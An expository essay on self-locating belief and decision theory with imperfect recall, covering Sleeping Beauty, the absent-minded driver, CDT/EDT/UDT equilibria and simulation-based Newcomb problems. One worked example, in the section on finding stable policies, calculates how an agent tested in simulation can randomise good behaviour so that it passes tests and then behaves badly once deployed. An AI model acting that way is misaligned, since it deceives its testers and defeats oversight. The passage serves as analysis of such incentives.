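Sleeping Beauty is the best-known puzzle about self-locating belief. In Adam Elga's version from 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. She never remembers an earlier awakening, and nothing in the room shows what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake up either way, so she has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

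Beauty only has to form a belief, but the agent in the absent-minded driver problem also has to act. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who leaves a bar at midnight and whose route has two intersections. Exiting at the first takes her to a disastrous area (payoff 0), exiting at the second takes her home (payoff 4), and driving past both takes her to a motel (payoff 1). The intersections look the same, and at either one she won't remember whether she has already passed the other.

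Without randomising, she can't get home, because a plan to exit would make her exit at the first intersection. Her best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. But when she reaches an intersection, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. She wants to abandon her plan, although her preferences haven't changed and she always knew that she would reach an intersection.

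Suppose she can toss a suitably biased coin at each intersection, and let p be her probability of continuing. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the ex ante optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3. The next question is whether a driver who recalculates at an intersection would stick to that policy.

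### Thirding and double halving

Let I be an information set, n a decision point in it, and π the policy that the agent believes she is following. Thirding gives each decision point a weight equal to its probability of being reached:

P(n | I) = P(n | π) / Fr(I | π)

Fr(I | π) is the expected number of visits to I, which is the sum of P(n | π) over all points n in I. It can be greater than 1. Sleeping Beauty has three possible awakenings, each with probability 1/2, so Fr is 1.5 and each awakening gets a credence of 1/2 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. Only one of them follows heads, so her credence in heads is also 1/3. This answer is called thirding, or the self-indication assumption (SIA).

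Double halving assigns probabilities to complete histories instead. For every history h that visits I at least once,

P(h | I) = P(h | π) / P(I | π)

Here P(I | π) is the probability of visiting I at least once. If a history visits I several times, the agent divides that history's probability equally among the visits. Beauty therefore gives 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to Monday after tails and 1/4 to Tuesday after tails. The rule is called "double" because she still gives heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Both histories contain exactly one Monday awakening, so the formula still gives each history 1/2. A halfer who conditioned on its being Monday would instead give heads (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

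Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules before philosophers began arguing about Sleeping Beauty, and said they had no firm view on which was right. The rules differ only when a history can visit the same information set more than once, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Otherwise Fr(I | π) equals P(I | π), and the two formulas give the same numbers.

### Which beliefs go with which theory

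Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 and uses thirding. She expects 1 + 2/3 visits to an intersection, so she gives the first intersection 3/5 and the second 2/5. A CDT agent treats her choice now as having no effect on what she does at the other intersection, where she expects to continue with probability 2/3. Therefore

U(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

U(continue) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

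She is indifferent, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. More generally, if she expects to continue with probability p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Exiting looks better if p is above 2/3 and continuing if it is below, so the ex ante optimal policy is the only stable one. The comparison between her options is correct even though the value of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 she expected in the bar. The value is higher because thirding counts the longer trips twice, and the short trip pays nothing.

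An EDT agent takes her choice of p as evidence that she chooses the same p at both intersections. If she uses double halving, each of the three possible trips keeps its ordinary probability, because every trip visits an intersection. Her expected utility is therefore 4p − 3p², the same formula she used in the bar, and she chooses p = 2/3.

The other two combinations lead her away from the best plan. A CDT agent who uses double halving gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3 when p = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so she abandons the plan. She has no reason to change p only when it reaches about 0.743. An EDT agent who uses thirding maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is proportional to her payoff per intersection visited instead of her payoff per trip. Continuing increases the number of visits she divides by, so she exits too often.

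| Theory | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT | Double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

Piccione and Rubinstein consider another mismatch, in which the driver keeps her thirding beliefs about her location fixed while choosing p for this intersection and any later one. The only policy she would not then want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19. When she considers a different p, she revises her prediction of what she will do later but not her estimate of whether she has already passed an exit, even though both depend on p.

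### Bets that exploit a mismatch

Bets on the coin in Sleeping Beauty show the problem more directly. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock designed against halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 either way. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice.

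The Sunday bet is fair, so the result depends on how she values the bet she is offered when she wakes.

| Theory | Probability of heads | Value of the bet on waking |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 |
| CDT | 1/3 | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 = −3.33 |
| EDT | 1/2 | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 |
| EDT | 1/3 | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 20 = −10 |

If the bookmaker improves the terms slightly, only the causal halfer accepts the bet. The evidential agents count a loss of 20 on tails because they expect to make the same choice at both awakenings. On Sunday, the expected value of always taking the bet on waking is −5, which is the evidential halfer's figure. The causal thirder's figure also comes to −5 once we multiply it by the expected number of awakenings, 1.5.

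Tails brings two awakenings, so a bet offered at each awakening should count double on tails. A thirder doubles the probability of tails relative to heads, and an EDT agent doubles the tails payoff. A causal halfer does neither, so she gives tails too little weight, while an evidential thirder gives it too much by doing both. A bookie can exploit the evidential thirder too. On Sunday, he offers her a bet that wins 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, and at each awakening he offers one that loses 30 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She values the awakening bet at 1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 20 = 3.33 and accepts it, but the bets together lose 5 whichever way the coin lands.

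Bets like these can show that a combination of beliefs and decision theory is bad, but not which of the two is at fault. Thirders have used Hitchcock's bets to argue against halving. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses the same observation to defend halving, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's situation. Piccione and Rubinstein had already found that double halving exposes a driver to a similar "money pump", with a bet that gains $1.10 in a history with one visit and loses $1 per visit in an equally likely history with two. The bet loses 45 cents on average. They assumed that she would evaluate each offer separately, as CDT recommends. An EDT agent with the same beliefs would refuse the bet.

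### The hierarchy of stable policies

The driver's problem has one information set and one stable policy. In general there can be many of both, and what holds is a hierarchy. A policy is a (CDT, GT) equilibrium if, at every information set the agent might reach, it uses only acts with the highest causal expected utility under thirding, assuming that she follows the policy at every other decision point. It is an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium if, at every such information set, no other probabilities for the acts would do better under double halving. Here she assumes that she would use the new probabilities on every visit to that set but would keep to the policy everywhere else. GT and GDH stand for generalised thirding and generalised double halving. In any finite game tree with one player and known probabilities for the chance moves:

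- every ex ante optimal policy is an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium;
- every (EDT, GDH) equilibrium is a (CDT, GT) equilibrium.

This result took about 25 years to reach its present form. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that every optimal policy is stable for an agent who uses thirding and treats her other selves' choices as fixed. In 2010 Rachael Briggs argued that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and variants of it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved that any policy UDT recommends is also consistent with CDT and thirding, for an agent with no memory who receives a series of observations and can respond only to the current one. Caspar Oesterheld then sketched the corresponding argument for EDT and double halving. Tewolde and colleagues credit the full hierarchy to a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, and prove it again in their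 own setting.

For the EDT half of the proof, note that what the agent does at an information set can't affect whether she reaches it, because she has to arrive before she can act. P(I | π) is therefore the same whatever probabilities she chooses at I, and so is her payoff in histories that never visit I. Her evidential calculation at I divides by the first constant and leaves out the second, and neither step changes which choice is best. She therefore chooses the probabilities at I that maximise ex ante utility, with her behaviour at other information sets held fixed. A policy that is optimal overall must satisfy this condition at every information set.

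The CDT half depends on small changes. Suppose the agent slightly increases the probability of act a at I, by an amount ε. This makes her more likely to take a on every visit to I. The chance that the change makes a difference on two visits in the same history is of order ε², which becomes negligible as ε shrinks. To a first approximation, then, the effect on ex ante utility is the sum of the effects of deviating on one visit at a time, weighted by the probability of making each visit. CDT with thirding uses the same weights, divided by the expected number of visits:

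∂EU/∂π(a | I) = Fr(I | π) × U(a | I)

For the driver, let c and e be the probabilities of continuing and exiting, so that EU = 4ce + c². The derivative of EU is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At the optimal policy, both derivatives equal 8/3, which is the expected number of visits (5/3) times the causal value of each act (8/5).

Tewolde and colleagues use this identity to show that the (CDT, GT) equilibria are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of ex ante utility. In this setting, a policy is a KKT point if, at each information set, the derivative of ex ante utility with respect to an act's probability is the same for every act the agent uses and no higher for any unused act. Any maximum satisfies this condition, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving a little probability from one act to another. An (EDT, GDH) equilibrium is a maximum at each information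 set taken separately, so it satisfies the condition too.

### Stable policies that are far from optimal

A KKT point doesn't have to be a maximum, even locally. Wei Dai illustrated this with a driver who gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for driving past both. She should keep driving. But if she follows CDT and expects to exit at every intersection, she can be sure that she is at the first one. She reasons that if she continued, she would exit at the second and get 0, so she exits and gets 1. If she continues with probability p at each intersection, her expected utility is (1 − p) + 2p², whose derivative is zero at p = 1/4. Continuing with probability 1/4 is therefore another stable policy for CDT with thirding, even though its value of 0.875 is the lowest of any policy in this problem. EDT with double halving avoids both mistakes. When there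 is only one information set, its equilibria are exactly the ex ante optimal policies, so the driver never exits.

When there are several information sets, the EDT agent can get stuck as well. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, the player chooses between L, C and R, and if she picks L, she faces the same choice again without remembering the first one. Later, at a different information set, she chooses between X and Y. She gets 5 for L, R and X in that order, 1 for R followed by Y, and nothing otherwise. If l, r, x and y are her probabilities for these acts,

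EU = 5lrx + ry

Choosing R and Y is worth 1. If she is going to choose Y, R is her best earlier choice, and if she always chooses R at once, Y is her best later choice. The policy is therefore an (EDT, GDH) equilibrium, even though randomising equally between L and R and then choosing X is worth 5/4. CDT with thirding also permits her to choose C and plan on X, for a payoff of 0. A single deviation to L or R gains nothing, since she needs one of each to win the 5. An EDT agent would prefer an even mixture of L and R, because she takes the mixture to apply on both visits.

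So a CDT agent can fail to coordinate with herself across visits to the same information set. An EDT agent coordinates across those visits but can fail to coordinate across different information sets. UDT evaluates whole policies, so it coordinates across both. In some problems CDT has no such difficulty. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that causal thirders maximise their ex ante payoff in additive games, where the total is the sum of separate payoffs from each awakening, and that causal halfers sometimes don't. Hitchcock's bets have this form. If an additive game also has a fixed number of awakenings, the ex ante payoff contains no products of the agent's own probabilities, so its only KKT points are its maxima.

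### "CDT=EDT=UDT"

Abram Demski had argued for some time that CDT and EDT coincide when a decision problem is represented carefully. He later summed up Taylor and Oesterheld's results in the slogan "CDT=EDT=UDT". In his first account, CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving were both equivalent to UDT 1.0, and UDT 1.1 added only the ability to coordinate a whole policy.

Dai objected that these theories differ in how well they coordinate. In his driver problem, for example, UDT 1.0 finds the right answer, but CDT with thirding can settle on exiting. He ranked UDT 1.0 highest, followed by EDT with double halving and then CDT with thirding. Demski accepted the objection and added notes that the equation was incorrect. The theorems support only the inclusions in the hierarchy. An equals sign would still be right for the original driver, because only one policy is stable there. In other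 problems, one has to list the stable policies before concluding that the agents will act alike.

### When the other decision point is a copy

These theorems apply even if the agent forgets nothing. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running one exact copy of the agent, and that the copy cares about how much money the real agent receives. The agent can't tell whether she is the copy or the original, so both are in the same information set. Each history contains two visits to that set, so an agent who uses thirding thinks she is equally likely to be either. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if she is the copy, and costs her $1,000 if she is the original. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

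Counterfactual mugging changes in the same way. Suppose that on heads, Omega runs a copy of the agent who sees that the coin landed tails and hears the request for $100. An agent who sees tails is then equally likely to be the original after tails or the copy after heads, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its ex ante value. Each history contains only one visit, so thirding and double halving give the same probabilities, and both CDT and EDT agents pay. In the earlier version they refused because they treated the coin's result as settled. Whether the theories agree about counterfactual mugging therefore depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which the usual version doesn't specify.

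This works only if all the copies want the same outcome, because the game tree assigns a single utility to each complete history. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, each twin wants a high payoff for herself. A CDT agent who is unsure which twin she is still defects, because defecting gets her 2 more whichever one she is. If both twins cared about their average payoff instead, CDT would recommend cooperating, since that would raise the average by 0.5 whatever the other twin did. The approach also requires the predictor to run an actual copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends to predictors that don't.

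### Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential agents

A weak point in the EDT half of the hierarchy is the assumption that an agent's choice at one information set is no evidence about her choices at others. Conitzer designed a set of bets that exploits EDT agents for whom the assumption is false, whether they are halfers or thirders.

Experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and tomorrow's room is grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's room is black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's room was black. Thirding and double halving both give these probabilities, since she never wakes in a white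 room twice. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin makes Tuesday's room grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin makes Tuesday's room the opposite colour to Monday's.

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
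| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is worth 1 on average, so everyone takes it. In the white room, a CDT agent refuses the new bet because it pays 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average and costs 24. An EDT agent faces the same choice in the black room, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black one. If she accepts, she expects to gain 18 if the coin came up opposite and lose 24 if it came up grey, for an average of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She therefore accepts in the white room, and by the same reasoning in the black room.

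A policy of always accepting the later bet loses 3 on average, so UDT also recommends refusing. Conitzer traces the EDT agent's mistake to a biased selection of cases. While she is in a white room, she can rule out the history where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Accepting in a black room loses money only in that history, so her calculation includes the black room's winnings but not its losses.

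The bets don't contradict the theorem. If she held her choice in the black room fixed, accepting in the white room would be worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and she would refuse. But it is hard to see how an EDT agent could justify holding it fixed, because any reason to accept in one room is an equally good reason to accept in the other. She could avoid the loss by choosing a policy for both rooms before the experiment, but then she would be following UDT.

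The problem is worse than the coloured rooms suggest, because two awakenings are rarely identical in every detail. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", the experimenters leave a piece of coloured paper in the room, choosing at random whether it is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the other way round. If Beauty sees red, three equally likely histories contain exactly one red awakening, and only one of them has heads, so a double halver's probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Briggs counted this instability against halving. If the double halver also takes her choice on seeing red as evidence of what she does on seeing blue, she becomes an evidential thirder in practice, and the same bets exploit her. A causal thirder's beliefs and choices don't change when she sees the paper. We can therefore rely on the match between EDT and double halving only after checking that the agent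 has the same information each time, or that her choices with different information are independent.

### How hard the stable policies are to find

The inclusions have a practical use, since finding a stable policy is often easier than finding an optimal one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, summarise what is known about problems with one player:

| Precision required | Ex ante optimal value | (EDT, GDH) equilibrium | (CDT, GT) equilibrium |
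|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ∃ℝ-complete | No known result | No known result |
| Error exponentially small | NP-complete | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| Error polynomially small | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

The column for optimal values concerns whether some policy reaches a given target value. The class ∃ℝ covers questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. PLS and CLS cover problems where a solution must exist because repeated local improvements must eventually end, although this may take an impractical number of steps. CLS lies within PLS, so finding a stable policy for CDT is no harder than finding one for EDT, and researchers believe it is strictly easier. The upper bounds for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of acts at each information set. Without that limit, finding a stable policy for EDT can be as hard as finding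 an optimal policy even with a single information set, because the stable policies are then the optimal ones. The CLS result also requires a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set that she visits at all.

In games with several players, the theories can also differ on whether a solution exists. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's causal approach to these games and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this causal kind. Nash equilibria and EDT equilibria may not exist, and the 2024 paper shows that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether they do is harder than NP.

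*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares these methods on 61 problems of three kinds. In one kind, a tester runs an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from reality. In another, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates but has to forget the unsuitable ones it has checked, as in a game of Battleship where the player forgets her misses. The rest are random game trees. The study tests Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees an optimal policy if it finishes, against seven methods that follow derivatives towards a KKT point. Each run had a limit of four hours, or twelve for three of the largest problems. The derivative-based methods started from 12 random policies on each problem, and the study reports their median results. The table shows results for five of the eight methods.

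| Method | Converged | Matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |

Regret matching shifts probability towards acts that would have done better in earlier rounds, and needs no tuning. AMSGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size, converged most often, but the experimenters had tried 27 settings for it on each problem and kept the fastest. Gurobi finished only on small trees, up to about 100,000 nodes for simulation problems and 20,000 for the others. On one simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi's best policy was worth 6.41 when it reached its time limit, whereas regret matching+ reached 8.54 in under 20 seconds.

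Among the problems the paper lists individually, the derivative-based methods reached an optimal policy in every case where Gurobi finished and so established the optimum. This suggests that the gap between CDT's stable policies and the best ones is often small, but the evidence comes from easy cases. On one random tree with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 1.00 when it ran out of time, while the other methods had stopped at values between 0.92 and 0.95. The paper also gives a problem where all the derivative-based methods converge to a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

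A simulation problem small enough to solve by hand has the same trap. Suppose that an agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed and 1 for behaving well, and nothing if the tester catches it behaving badly in simulation. Before deployment there is a 4/5 chance of a test and, if the agent passes, a 4/5 chance of one more. If g is its probability of behaving well,

EU(g) = (10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

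The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.43. Always behaving badly has an expected payoff of only 2, but it is also stable under CDT with thirding. An agent that expects to behave badly at the next opportunity values behaving well now at only 1.8, because it gains too little from passing one test.

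## Extending the match to predictors that are not exact copies

CDT with thirding favours one-boxing by $499,500 if Newcomb's predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. The usual statement of the problem doesn't mention a copy, but several writers argue that the agent should still give some credence to being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask how far such beliefs can make CDT agree with the ex ante optimal policy.

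### The case for thinking you might be simulated

The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator. If the predictor couldn't reproduce some process in the agent's head, she could base her choice on that process and escape prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* makes a similar argument about predictors that are around 99.99% accurate. A person's choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, so the predictor would have to simulate both her thoughts and her surroundings. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, adds that a simulation serves its purpose only if the agent can't tell whether she is in it. He concludes that being simulated makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she has to choose without knowing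 where she is in the problem.

One reader of the forum post objected that this lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. A reply in the same discussion treats the agent and the simulation as two people who decide separately. The simulated one decides before the predictor fills the box and the real one decides afterwards, so all the causation runs forwards. The agent just doesn't know which of them she is, much as someone might know that she descends from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. (In functional decision theory, by contrast, a single decision influences both the act and the forecast.)

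Even a small credence that she is the simulation is enough for CDT to favour one-boxing. One-boxing gains her $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so her credence only has to exceed 1 in 1,001. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes this point about transparent boxes, where seeing the million doesn't prove that she is real because a simulation could see it too. If the predictor always runs two simulations, her credence in being one of them is two-thirds under either thirding or halving.

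The argument requires a simulated agent to care about how much money the real one gets, which may be a weak point, as the forum post acknowledges. It also requires that the agent could be the simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* assumes functionalism, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would have no experiences can tell from her own experience that she isn't it, and on the paper's account, she should then take both boxes. The paper also acknowledges that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem, because the agent in that problem is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and she can't know this if she may be the simulation. On that reading, cases with highly accurate predictors aren't versions of Newcomb's problem, so CDT's advice about them isn't advice about Newcomb's problem.

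The agent also has to know what the simulation is for. If the predictor used it to decide whether to reward two-boxing in some other game, a simulated agent would help her counterpart by taking both boxes.

### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is 75% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. Suppose that it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it doesn't simulate her and fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one decision point on heads and two on tails. Thirding gives each of the three a credence of 1/3, and only one of them is a simulation, so

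U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

One-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000. Dividing the difference of $499,000 by the expected 1.5 decision points gives $332,667 again.

With double halving, her credence in being simulated is only 1/4, but one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by $249,250. The lower credence matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. If it simulates her 0.14% of the time and otherwise fills the box at random, it is 50.07% accurate, and one-boxing is $400 better ex ante. A causal thirder one-boxes, but a causal halfer has only a 0.07% credence in being simulated and prefers taking both boxes by about $299.

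Predictors with the same accuracy can work in different ways, and the agent's credences depend on the method:

| How the 75% predictor works | Expected decision points | Credence in being a simulation that counts | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates her half the time, otherwise fills the box at random | 1.5 | 1/3 | $332,667 |
| Always simulates her, and goes by the result 75% of the time | 2 | 1/2 | $249,500 |
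| Works as in the first row, but also runs a simulation that it ignores | 2.5 | 1/5 | $199,600 |

The advantage is always $499,000 divided by the expected number of decision points, so the agent can choose correctly even if it is wrong about the predictor's method.

### Which predictors simulations can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues call any part of the world a "dependant" if the agent believes its behaviour depends on her policy. A dependant is in effect a copy if its dependence function F leaves the policy unchanged. For the 75% predictor, F(q) = 0.25 + 0.5q, where q is the agent's probability of one-boxing and F(q) is the probability that the predictor fills the box.

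The first construction replaces each dependant with N simulations of the agent. Each simulation independently samples an act from the agent's policy, and a fixed rule turns the N acts into the dependant's behaviour. Only exact copies of the agent then make choices, so the theorem about CDT and thirding applies.

This works if and only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. The probability that the simulations produce a given sequence of acts is a product of the agent's own probabilities, and the rule can only add such products with non-negative weights. The 75% predictor qualifies because 0.25 + 0.5q equals 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q).

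Some polynomials can't be matched by a rule that uses a finite number of simulations of the agent. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) when the agent cooperates with probability p. It never cooperates if she always defects, so the rule must prescribe defection whenever all N simulations defect. But at p = 1/2 the dependant is certain to cooperate, while all the simulations defect with probability 1/2^N, so no finite N works. With two acts, this is the only kind of obstacle. A polynomial works if the dependant is never certain to perform either act while the agent is randomising, or if it always performs the same act.

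If an exact model exists, the policies that CDT with thirding permits are the KKT points of ex ante utility, just as they are for exact copies. These policies therefore include every ex ante optimal policy, and they don't depend on the choice of simulation model.

CDT may still permit very bad policies. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, so that

EU(q) = $1,000,000 × (3q² − 2q³) + $1,000 × (1 − q)

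The best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, which is worth 8 cents more than always one-boxing. If one simulation two-boxes, the other two will nearly always outvote it, so the agent can occasionally take the extra $1,000 at little risk. (*When to take one box, when to take two* likewise finds that randomising may be best against several unreliable simulations.) CDT permits this policy, but it also permits always two-boxing, which pays $1,000. An agent who expects to two-box expects the other simulations to do the same, so a single vote for one-boxing would not change the majority.

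### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea chooses once whether to cooperate. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she faces the choice on two awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
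| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea believes that Theodora thinks much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

So even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability only 5/6. Dorothea gets 3 if Theodora cooperates on both awakenings, whatever Dorothea does, and another 2 if Dorothea defects, whatever Theodora does. Her ex ante payoff is therefore 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p).

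Simulations can model this case exactly. On each awakening, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 in being the real one.

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations on that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Switching the majority to cooperation then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating on that awakening by 2/3. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is 3. Therefore

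U(cooperate) − U(defect) = 6/7 × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Theodora's, on each awakening | Ex ante payoff | U(cooperate) − U(defect) | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 0.21 | No |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

CDT permits cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the ex ante optimal policy, but it also permits pure defection and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. It rules out pure cooperation. Under either pure policy, the simulations on each awakening all make the same choice, so no single simulation can change the majority, and Dorothea has a reason to defect in case she is real.

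Without the simulations, a CDT agent in Dorothea's position would defect. The new beliefs let her justify the best policy but don't give her a reason to prefer it to the other two.

### Dependence that is only continuous or differentiable

In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would have cooperated with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that the probability of Theodora cooperating on both awakenings is also 0.8p + 0.1, so Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). The ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, so the best policy is always to cooperate.

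A square root isn't a polynomial, so no exact simulation model exists, but a model can come arbitrarily close. Theodora could run N simulations, count how many cooperate, and apply F to the observed frequency as if it were Dorothea's true probability. If F is continuous, this approximation converges uniformly to F as N grows. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any such series of approximations, one can choose a policy that CDT permits in each approximate problem so that these policies converge to the set of ex ante optimal policies. In this example, CDT permits only the policy of always cooperating once N is large enough.

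That guarantee is weaker than the one for exact models, because other policies can be limits too. Adding tiny ripples to each approximation can create another policy that CDT permits at the top and bottom of every ripple. The ripples can get shallower and closer together as the approximations improve. Cooper and colleagues show that with such ripples, every policy in a simple two-act problem is the limit of policies that CDT permits. The ex ante optimal policies are special in that some series of policies that CDT permits approaches them whichever approximations one uses.

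The third construction avoids this by matching F only near the policy the agent expects to follow. A CDT agent compares single acts while holding the rest of her policy fixed, so she only needs to know how F responds to small changes in her policy. The number of simulations and the rule for using them may therefore differ from one expected policy to another. Her policy is evidence about which simulations exist, though it doesn't cause them to exist. A local model exists at a policy exactly when F is differentiable there.

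The fourth construction, generalised generalised thirding, has no simulations. It gives each dependant j a weight ρ_j and a transformation τ_j. If the agent finds herself in the dependant's position and does a, the dependant follows the policy τ_j(a). For a small shift ε from her policy π towards another policy π′, these have to satisfy

F_j(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F_j(π) + ε ρ_j [τ_j(π′) − F_j(π)]

where τ_j(π′) is the average of τ_j(a) over the acts in π′. Her credence in being at a decision point that belongs to dependant j is then proportional to ρ_j times the expected number of visits to that point. This is thirding with an extra factor for how strongly the dependant responds to her. If a simulation model is available, setting ρ_j to its number of simulations gives the same beliefs.

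| Construction | What F must be | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation model | A polynomial with no negative coefficients | CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy |
| Limit of simulation models | Continuous | Policies that CDT permits in the approximations converge to the ex ante optimal set |
| Local simulation model | Differentiable | CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy |
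| Generalised generalised thirding | Differentiable | CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy |

The first, third and fourth constructions permit exactly the same policies wherever they all apply. Their credences can differ widely, as the medicated Dorothea shows when she expects to cooperate for certain:

| Model | Weighted decision points | Credence in being Dorothea | U(cooperate) − U(defect) |
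|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations on each awakening | 201 | 1/201 | about 0.004 |
| Local model with one simulation on each awakening | 3 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
| Generalised generalised thirding, with weight 1 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora | 5 | 1/5 | 0.16 |

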